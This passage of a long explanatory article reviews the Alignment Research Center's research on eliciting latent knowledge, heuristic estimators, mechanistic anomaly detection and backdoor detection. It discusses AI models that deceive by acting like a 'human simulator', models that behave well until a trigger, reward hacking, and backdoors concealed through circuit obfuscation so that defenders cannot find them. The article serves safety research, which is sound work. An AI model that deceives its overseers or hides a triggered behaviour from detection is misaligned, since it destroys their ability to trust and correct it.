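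The figures are slightly off, because ARC's own simple case of tampering takes 200 steps, not fewer than 100. The example works if the tampering takes 2,200 steps and exposing it takes 210. The error does not affect ARC's argument, but it is the kind that peer review is meant to catch.

The responses clearly led to new writing, and in early 2022 ARC held a contest for further strategies that drew 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether any comment changed the report itself. Outsiders cannot compare the December 2021 text with the present one, because Google does not show a document's earlier versions to people who can only read or comment on it.

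### What a referee would ask for

The report's simplest and most secure conclusion is that if two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, we cannot use their scores on that data to determine which will be honest elsewhere. This follows from the description of the reporters and needs no experiment. It does not settle which reporter training would produce, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that the answer is not obvious. They show that training could produce a dishonest reporter, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

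A referee would next look for an exact statement of the problem, and the report comes closest to one in an appendix. It starts from an ordinary network M with weights θ and a loss function ℒ, which training tries to minimize. A solution consists of a modified network M⁺, which can also answer questions, and a way to train it with similar resources. The trained M⁺ must run about as fast as M and achieve a similar loss when nobody asks it anything. When asked a question Q, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

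Anyone could measure the speed and the loss, but the condition on answers is harder to check because ARC, as it acknowledges, has no formal definition of knowledge. It instead lists signs that a network knows a fact. One is that some feature of the network's calculations reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of why the network predicts well. ARC leaves the final decision to human judgement and does not expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem.

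ARC defends leaving "knowledge" undefined on the grounds that the known failures are blatant. A predictor that has planned for a fake diamond plainly has the information that the real one is missing, whatever knowledge turns out to be. This defence seems fair for a list of failed strategies, because a breaker needs only one clear failure to reject a strategy. It would be much weaker support for a claimed solution, which also has to work in the unclear cases. Without a definition of knowledge, the method can therefore eliminate strategies but could not by itself certify a success.

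A related problem is that "plausible" is not precisely defined, even though it determines which stories count against a strategy. In *My research methodology* Christiano calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise", partly because he cannot say exactly what makes a story plausible or which facts about the world a solution may rely on. He suspects that there is a precise problem behind it, but he has not yet found it, and a referee for a theory conference would probably reject the work until he did.

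Long before the report, researchers had discussed how to match an AI's concepts to human ones, a problem they called ontology identification. ARC says that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit, deserve significant credit. It describes its main contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches and the difficulty. Most of the counterexamples concern mismatches between the AI's concepts and human ones, and ARC was unsure whether these mismatches accounted for 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

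The report is still useful despite these gaps. Anyone who proposes to make AI honest by training it on human answers now has a specific objection to address, and can look up several natural replies and how they fail. A survey of a field could offer something similar, but a journal would be more likely to publish one after the field had produced results.

### From argument to experiment

Other researchers have tried to study the problem in real language models. EleutherAI, an AI research group with a project of the same name, says the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is some variation on asking it. The answers can be false even if the model has no tendency to deceive, because a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and the likely continuation may be false. *Article review*, a forum post on work by Burns, Ye and colleagues, gives the extreme case of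 a model that writes in Danish that it speaks no Danish.

Burns and colleagues looked for directions inside language models (patterns of activity across many neurons) that separate true statements from false ones. They used no labels marking which statements are true. This matters for the vault problem because a method that doesn't use human labels can't reproduce errors in them.

However, removing the labels does not settle which kind of reporter a researcher has found, because on most questions, sorting statements by what people generally believe gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by whether they are true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu raise the simplest version of this worry when they discuss interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. A researcher who looks for a neuron that represents the diamond might find one that represents whether a person thinks the diamond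 is there. Good results on questions with well-known answers cannot rule this out.

A more informative experiment would use questions to which the experimenters know the answers but the people labelling the training data do not. ARC proposes something similar in a footnote, suggesting that reporters be trained on weaker data and tested against overseers whose judgements played no part in the training. A reporter that repeated the weaker labellers' mistakes would be behaving like a human simulator, while one that corrected them would give researchers some evidence that it was using the predictor's latent knowledge.

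Finding human simulators in ordinary models would show that the failure ARC imagined does occur. Finding honest reporters would suggest that the failure is less likely in models of that kind, which matters a good deal to anyone deploying one, but it would not meet ARC's demand for a method that works however a network reasons.

### The idea that lasted

ARC was then most excited about an approach it could barely describe. People expect a model's answers to be consistent. If the diamond is in the room at ten minutes, for example, it is probably still there at eleven. Both reporters can give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because it reads them off structure in the predictor, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could tell which reason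 applied, they could train for the direct translator.

Running the model on many inputs is a crude way to check whether the pattern holds. A better approach would explain what causes it. For example, one neuron might represent the diamond at ten minutes and another at eleven, with a strong connection between them. ARC hoped to reward reporters whose consistency had a simple explanation of this kind, but admitted it had no good answer to the question "what are reasons?"

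In his 2024 overview, Hilton described some of the report's approaches as somewhat related to the explanations that ARC was still trying to define. ARC also remained interested in the reasons behind a network's outputs through its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag an output that looks normal but has an unusual cause. For either use, ARC needed to define an explanation of a network's behaviour precisely enough for an algorithm to work with.

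## Formal definitions: heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

Mathematicians already have a precise definition of one kind of explanation, the formal proof. A proof checker is a short program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and outputs whether the argument proves the statement, disproves it, or does neither. In November 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, for heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. The estimator takes a precisely defined quantity, such as the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, together with a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

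Unlike a proof checker, a heuristic estimator always gives an answer, even before it receives any arguments. One valid proof settles a question, but there can be reasonable heuristic arguments both for and against a claim, so the estimator has to combine them. People or another program supply the arguments, and the quality of those arguments limits how good the estimate can be.

The starting guess comes from the presumption of independence. To estimate the average of a product XY without knowing how X and Y are related, the estimator multiplies the average of X by the average of Y. It keeps that guess until it receives an argument that X and Y are related.

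### Three fair bits

Suppose a small circuit has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One gate computes A = x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Another computes B = x₁ AND x₃. The last gate computes A AND B, and we want to know how often it outputs 1.

With no arguments, the estimator multiplies the input probabilities at every gate, giving 1/4 for each of A and B and 1/16 for the output. The true answer is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because x₁ feeds both gates. Whenever A is 1, x₁ is also 1, which raises the chance that B is 1 from 1/4 to 1/2.

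An argument can correct the estimate by including the covariance of A and B, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since x₂ and x₃ are unrelated, the covariance comes entirely from the shared bit, x₁, and equals the variance of x₁ times the averages of x₂ and x₃, or 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate of 1/16 gives the exact value, 1/8. In a large circuit, the arguments would list the covariances worth tracking, and the estimator would treat everything else as independent.

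A shared input can also make the estimate too high. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the last gate outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 with probability 3/8, so assuming independence gives an estimate of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 30/64. But the two inputs depend on a common bit, so they agree more often than independent inputs would, and the true probability is 16/64.

### Six conditions and two near misses

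Many programs fit this description, most of them useless. Christiano and colleagues therefore listed six conditions that a good estimator should meet:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments come with it |
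| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal because nobody has defined exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

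Even so, the list rules out some estimators, such as one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be two numbers, each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four possible combinations of values holds. The midpoint estimator gives each combination a probability of 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2. But it also correctly estimates the number of combinations that hold as 1, so it violates linearity.

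The list allows a valid argument to make the estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing that they add up to 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. No estimator can avoid this without already knowing B and C.

In 2022 ARC's researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, met every condition except respect for proofs, which it violated badly. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, the method uses 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6, or −1.2, although a square cannot be negative.

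Replacing negative answers with zero would discard the information behind them, and a simple version of that fix would also break linearity. A better repair in this example is to estimate the missing covariance. X is closely tied to Y, and Y to Z, so a reasonable guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. But the same failure occurs when the missing information concerns how a larger group of variables behaves together, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for that case that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

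Neyman's doctoral thesis contains a second method that almost succeeds. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes, he wrote down every constraint that linearity and respect for proofs place on the estimates for a logic circuit, then had an algorithm find numbers that satisfied them all. The resulting estimates meet both conditions, but adding an uninformative argument can change them. This method and the previous one fail on different conditions, which suggests that the difficulty is in meeting all the conditions at once.

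### Good arguments and spurious ones

The presumption of independence can lead to high confidence in false conclusions. The reasoning that predicts infinitely many twin primes also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability was calculated by assuming independence, so it accounted for chance but not for the possibility that the argument had missed a connection between x and x + 1.

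Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ is a less obvious case. The heuristic argument treats sums of two cubes as unrelated to cubes, so it predicts infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three with a and b up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The real reason is that every large solution comes from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. An estimator given this argument should lower the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

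A heuristic estimator should not change its answer drastically whenever someone offers an argument. The main open problem in the 2022 preprint is to find an estimator that accepts good heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones. Christiano and colleagues had no definition of "spurious", so they relied on cases where experts would be astonished if the accepted estimate changed much, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶. For each case, there should be a formal version of the accepted argument that keeps the estimate close to the accepted value, no matter what other arguments anyone adds, even ones chosen to mislead.

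This makes the goal testable, but the test depends on expert opinion about which estimates are settled. Any fixed list of cases is also easy to pass by writing the answers into the program. The authors therefore said they expected to publish a larger collection of examples and keep a private set for testing proposals. ARC had not released such a collection by October 2026.

They had some evidence that there would be enough examples. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition, they could not guard against their own bias or measure how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion.

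An argument can also mislead without containing a mistake. Suppose someone computes all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones. Every step is correct, but the estimate may be far too high. In 2024 ARC's researchers had not settled whether the estimator should detect this selective choice of terms or whether a separate measure of quality should give the argument a lower score.

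### Why sampling fits the definition

ARC wants arguments that show why a quantity has its value, but the definition of a heuristic estimator does not require them. A program that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results also meets it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to distinguish such programs formally but found no way to do so. Banning randomness would not help, because a program could choose its inputs with a fixed formula whose output looks random.

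They settled for an informal distinction between deduction, which works forward from the structure of the circuit, and induction, which assumes that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Winer illustrates this in his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center with the task of estimating the average score of all numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

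Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling gives an average of 200/1,000, or 0.2, by assuming the other billion numbers are similar. A deductive estimator might start from the presumption that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. In that case the 1,000 results provide no evidence about the remaining numbers, and the estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If the scores did lean towards +1, this estimate would be badly wrong until someone supplied an argument explaining why.

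The deductive estimator appeals to safety researchers because it does not rely on a model's good behaviour continuing. ARC wants to avoid that assumption because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tries. Winer calls this kind of estimate mechanistic and admits that ARC still has no clear definition of the word, so ARC's definitions have the same gap in 2026 as in 2022.

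### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

By 2024 ARC had concluded that linearity and respect for proofs, the best developed of the six conditions, were not strict enough. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, by Christiano, Hilton, Neyman, Xu and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, explores the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator can predict that its estimate is probably too low, it should already have given a higher one.

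The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no arguments, each digit is assumed equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 then lowers it to 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

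Suppose the estimator has only the proof about √101, and someone asks it to estimate what its own answer will be after the proof about √102. It should return 90.5, its present estimate, because it has no reason to expect a change in either direction. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement, called iterated estimation, is then

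G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second requirement, error orthogonality, concerns estimates of other quantities. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π, it demands that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of X based on arguments the estimator already has. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, which would mean that the estimate of Y had not used all the information in those arguments. Similar rules about averages are theorems in ordinary probability theory, but for heuristic estimators they are only proposals.

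Both proposals have the drawback of requiring the estimator to estimate its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions of that form, without improving any other estimate. The conditions also give little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the code of the estimator researchers are trying to find.

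The five authors therefore tried a version that avoids self-reference. It uses a probability distribution over problems and a predictor X, an easily computed number that helps to estimate Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if its error, Y − f(Y), multiplied by X, averages zero over the distribution. When X is 1, this means the errors themselves must average zero. The authors proved that an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to its estimates cannot reduce its average squared error.

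Suppose Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, because the missing term, 2c₁, averages zero. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the error is 2c₁, and anyone who knows c₁ can correct it. Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, always gives an estimator that is accurate with respect to all of them.

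The weights are hard to compute. The test problem is to estimate the average product of n random quantities that follow a joint bell-curve distribution with averages of zero. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the quantities into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four quantities have three such divisions, but twenty have 654,729,075, so an argument can realistically cover only groups of divisions with a convenient structure.

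To combine two such arguments by regression, the estimator must compute how many divisions they share. The paper proves that this is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect a fast method. If they are right, no fast method can combine arguments exactly by weighted sum. The paper conjectures that no other kind of fast method for combining them exists.

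They also prove a more encouraging theorem about approximate answers. Their algorithm draws random divisions from one argument, checks how many also appear in the other, and uses that count to set approximate weights. The result is nearly accurate with high probability. However, the running time grows quickly when the arguments overlap heavily, and it can become exponential when two enormous sets differ by a single division.

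A second test problem, estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers, showed that accuracy could also conflict with common sense. To compute the permanent, one picks one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the products over every possible choice. If no entry is negative, the permanent cannot be negative. Yet using regression to combine three simple estimates, each derived from a different independence assumption, gave a negative estimate for some tables with no negative entries.

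A more natural way to combine the three estimates was to multiply two of them and divide by the third. This never gave a negative answer for such tables, but it was not accurate in the required sense. The researchers also objected that someone has to choose the distribution of problems, and that the choice seemed arbitrary. They concluded that accuracy could not adequately replace the two earlier conditions, and said they had no formal version of the principle that satisfied them.

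### How a definition earns trust

The 2024 preprint proposed a precise condition, worked out what it implied, and found good reasons to reject it. A definition that fails in an informative way can still be progress, much as a failed hypothesis can be in experimental work. Anyone who wants to define good heuristic reasoning by its average error over a distribution now has to explain what to do about tables of positive numbers with negative estimates.

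Success is harder to recognise, because a theorem could show that an estimator meets every condition on a list but not that the list describes good reasoning. Neyman's circuit algorithm, for example, provably meets two attractive conditions but still responds to uninformative arguments. A referee could check that proof without learning whether the conditions were worth meeting.

Mathematicians have accepted formal definitions of informal ideas before. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in very different terms, yet their definitions covered exactly the same functions. Logicians took this agreement as strong evidence that both had captured the everyday idea of following a procedure. Useful theorems about computation then gave further reason to keep the definition. Christiano and colleagues hoped for similar success with heuristic arguments, and compared the possible benefits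 with those of formalising proof. So far they do not have one estimator that meets all their conditions, so they cannot yet check whether different definitions agree.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimators would be of limited use if some facts had no explanation. The 2022 preprint therefore discusses whether every true mathematical statement is at least plausible on heuristic grounds. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that whenever heuristic arguments make a true statement look almost impossible, some further argument makes it plausible again.

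Christiano and colleagues took encouragement from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason. If you count powers of primes along with the primes themselves, the two remainders should be equally common. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often to compensate. Nobody has fully proved this, but the argument makes the pattern unsurprising. The researchers thought most well-studied patterns of this sort had an adequate heuristic explanation, even though many had no proof.

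According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2023 that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He called this a no-coincidence principle, and ARC adopted the name. In an overview for ARC, Hilton warns that a single behaviour without an explanation could be an obstacle to ARC's approach.

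Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute because it does not define "outrageous" or "reason". In the 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that one can always recover the input from the output. For a circuit that acts on 3n bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

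An example with n = 10, where the circuit acts on 30 bits, shows why this would be surprising. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them like a random shuffle, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so the expected number that do is about 1,024. Under the presumption of independence, the chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property therefore almost certainly has it because of something about its design.

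ARC conjectured that there is a fast checking program that takes such a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice must make the program accept. For at least 99 percent of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. The advice serves as the explanation, and the second requirement rules out a program that accepts whatever advice it is given.

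The advice need not be a proof, because the checker may be wrong about up to 1 percent of random circuits. This allowance matters because if every circuit with the property had a short proof of it, a large class of statements that something does not exist would also have short proofs, which most complexity theorists doubt. Whether they do is the NP versus coNP question, one of the hardest in the field. If short proofs always existed, ARC's conjecture would follow, so refuting the conjecture outright would also settle that question. Critics are more likely to show that the conjecture conflicts with another widely believed assumption.

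The conjecture only requires that good advice exist. Explaining a real network also requires finding that advice, which cryptography suggests could be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. The conjecture could still be true for such programs, since the advice might describe the original program and how it was rewritten. But someone with only the rewritten code would have no practical way to recover that advice. ARC's plan to record structure during training is meant to avoid this problem.

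John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson have since looked for a similar setting in neural networks. Researchers can recognise a coincidence in a network only if they know how a network without special structure would behave. Dunbar and Aaronson found that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the function applied at each neuron averages zero on normally distributed inputs. They proposed such networks as a candidate setting for the conjecture, which gives researchers a better place to test it but does not show that it is true.

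In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer calls the general principle one of the oldest parts of the agenda and ARC's thinking about how to write down structure half-baked. He says that finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag". Few research groups state so openly what would count against them, although he sets no deadline.

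### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's most ambitious use for explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault example, this would mean detecting when the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the camera is rigged rather than because the diamond is there.

A heuristic estimator would make this idea more precise. Researchers would first look for a set of arguments from which the estimator correctly predicts that the network's average loss, the score that training tries to minimise, is low on the training data. Those arguments would be their explanation of why the network usually does well. They would then check whether the same explanation covers the network's apparent success on a new input. If it does not, the network may be succeeding for a different reason, and they would treat the output as suspect.

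This would be more useful than a list of known tricks, because researchers would only need to understand normal behaviour well enough to notice a departure from it, without having to imagine the rigged camera in advance. Winer writes that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, and reward hacking, in which it scores highly in ways its developers did not intend.

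It is hard to define when two reasons differ. No two inputs produce exactly the same calculations inside a network, so a very narrow explanation would make every new input look anomalous. But a very broad one might cover the rigged camera as well as the real diamond. Researchers could also "explain" the low loss by listing every training example and calculating the loss on each, which would be correct but give them no information about new inputs.

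ARC has considered scoring explanations so that an exhaustive list does badly. Christiano and colleagues suggested subtracting a penalty for length, because such a list leaves as many coincidences unexplained as there were at the start. ARC later developed the idea under the name surprise accounting. In his 2024 overview for ARC, Hilton called it an informal framework with many missing details. He also pointed out that some weights may have no explanation except that training adjusted them to match an average, much as chess players value a queen at a certain number of pawns because of how games tend to go. A detector would have to accept such facts as normal without accepting everything else that has no explanation.

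Experimenters can still study the idea without a definition. They could train a model so that two different mechanisms lead to equally good answers, then test whether a detector can distinguish them. A good result would be useful but hard to interpret, because inputs that trigger the second mechanism usually differ from ordinary inputs in other ways. The detector might be responding to those differences rather than to the change in mechanism. Researchers would need cases in which the inputs look equally ordinary and only the mechanism changes.

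Winer wrote in his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that mechanistic anomaly detection has neither a well-defined conjecture nor serious evidence behind it. He had no idea how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC did either, though many of his colleagues still thought it possible. ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it works on explaining why models achieve a low loss at all.

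## Theorems and experiments that went through peer review

In 2024 four ARC researchers precisely defined a problem close to mechanistic anomaly detection, and a computer science conference accepted their proofs about it. The problem was how to detect a backdoor, a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger.

At least two of ARC's five preprints have passed peer review. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, appeared in the 2025 proceedings of Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS). The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, accepted *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton. ARC also funded *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*,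 by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, which appeared at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, in December 2024. It is not among the five preprints because ARC did not release it.

In each paper, the researchers replaced part of ARC's question with something a referee could check. How much the paper shows about ARC's agenda depends on which part they replaced.

### A game with a hidden trigger

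The backdoor paper considers functions that answer 0 or 1 to any string of n bits. The defender knows that the function comes from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and plays a game against an attacker:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs, D, and an original function, f, from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f\*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a small fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
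4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can ask for its outputs on random inputs. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

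Christiano and colleagues make the attacker choose f before seeing the trigger, then find a backdoor for whatever trigger comes up. If the attacker saw the trigger first, the defender could do no better than guess, even for a very simple class of functions. Suppose the class contains only functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could pick the f that answers 1 on the trigger, and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would receive a function with a 1 in a random place and an input on which it almost certainly answers 0.

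This definition doesn't require a way to tell when two reasons differ, which was the problem that stopped mechanistic anomaly detection. In the game, f\* and f give different answers on the trigger, which anyone who has both functions can check.

### When a defender can win

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least c, and 0 otherwise" has VC dimension 1, because these rules can give either answer on any single number, but none of them answers 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger.

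The main theorem gives the highest confidence any defender can reach for a class F as

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and the formula holds as the VC dimension grows. The defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/VC(F).

The defender can win by predicting what the original function would have answered. Say the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one input in ten million. The defender draws about two million random inputs, records the function's answers, and uses a known learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered input. If it contains none, the prediction is wrong at most about once in 2,000 times. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the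 function's answer. The proof shows that, with enough repetitions, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 0.15 percent.

The strategy fails when the backdoor can change the function's answers on as many as one input in 1,000. The attacker can then use 1,000 equally likely inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers, and flip the answer on one of them. The new function is as typical of the class as the original, so the defender can't tell that it was changed.

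The proof adapts earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data, which uses a prediction method from 1994. This helps referees, because they can compare the new argument with one specialists already know.

### When computing time runs out

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so it has no practical use. The remaining theorems address what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible algorithm.

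A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a fast algorithm can use random examples to produce a rule that is very probably almost right. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, by using the fast algorithm in the same voting strategy. They also show that the reverse fails in a model where programs may consult an enormous table of random answers, by constructing a class that a defender can protect but no fast algorithm can learn. They conjecture that an ordinary cryptographic function could replace the table, but say they have no natural example of such a class.

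Their most discouraging theorem concerns polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes practically any feasible computation. It rests on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that circuits can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss.

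The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random and makes two scrambled versions of it, one of which gives the opposite answer on the trigger alone. The defender can neither predict the right answer nor find the special case in the scrambled circuit. On inputs of 100 bits, the backdoor affects one input in about 10³⁰. By the first theorem, a defender with unlimited time would almost always detect such a tiny change, so the only obstacle is limited computing time.

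Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the steps the suspicious input takes to reach its leaf, and flag it if the path is unusually long. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also disagree on every input that follows the same paths through both. If both paths were short, many inputs would follow them and the trees would disagree too often, so at least one path must be long. Random inputs rarely take long paths in a small tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, fewer than one in a million takes 30 steps or more.

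This defence needs no random examples and takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. It is the part of the paper closest to the kind of explanation ARC hopes to find, but it is hard to extend. For logical formulas, one might check for a gate that receives an unlikely combination of inputs, but this would miss the backdoor in a formula Thomas Read found, where every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. That backdoor shows up only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

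### The analogy to deception

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied backdoors because a deceptively aligned model, like a backdoored one, would behave well until a trigger appeared. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, D is the training data, and x\* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. ARC's 2024 overview also compares a backdoor defence to distinguishing one mechanism from another, and a mechanistic defence to a heuristic explanation.

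The paper itself points out that the analogy is flawed because the defender's success in the game depends on the attacker having to use a random trigger. Deceptive behaviour would arise from the model's design and training data, and nothing would force its trigger to be random. Learning-based defences, which produced the strongest general theorem, are therefore of doubtful value here. If training produced a deceptive model, training another model to check it might produce the same deception.

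Triggers may also be easier to detect in real models than the result on circuits suggests. Developers see the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the paper's construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game that give the defender more information about how the function was made, which is close to ARC's later plan to record structure during training.

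Other theorists were working on a similar problem at the same time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) study how to remove the effects of a backdoor without detecting it, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, published at a leading theory conference. The defender can query the model but not inspect it. This separate group had no stake in ARC's agenda, so its choice of a closely related question is some evidence that the question has independent interest.

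### Estimating outputs too rare to see

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC introduces Wu and Hilton's paper as its first empirical paper. A rare catastrophe is hard to define precisely enough for an experiment, so Wu and Hilton study whether a small language model outputs one particular token (a word or piece of a word).

Wu and Hilton state the problem in their conference slides as follows. Given a model M, a distribution D over input texts and a target token t, estimate

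Pr[M(x) = t] for x drawn from D.

The model always outputs the token it scores highest, so only the input is random. The researchers tested four estimation methods on three small transformers (the kind of network behind modern language models) and eight input distributions. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

The bottom of that range reflects a limit on any such experiment, because researchers have to know the right answer to score an estimate. The straightforward way to find it is to run the model billions of times, which is feasible for a small model and a one-in-a-billion event but not for the much rarer failures of a large model, where the estimates would be most useful.

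Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target and then corrects for making those inputs more common. Suppose a token appears only when the input contains two particular words, each with probability 1/1,000, so the true rate is one in a million. A researcher can instead generate inputs in which each word appears half the time, and the token then appears in a quarter of the runs. Each word is now 500 times as common as it should be, so each success counts for only (1/500)², or four in a million. The estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. But if another combination of words also produces the token and the search misses it, the estimate will usually be too low.

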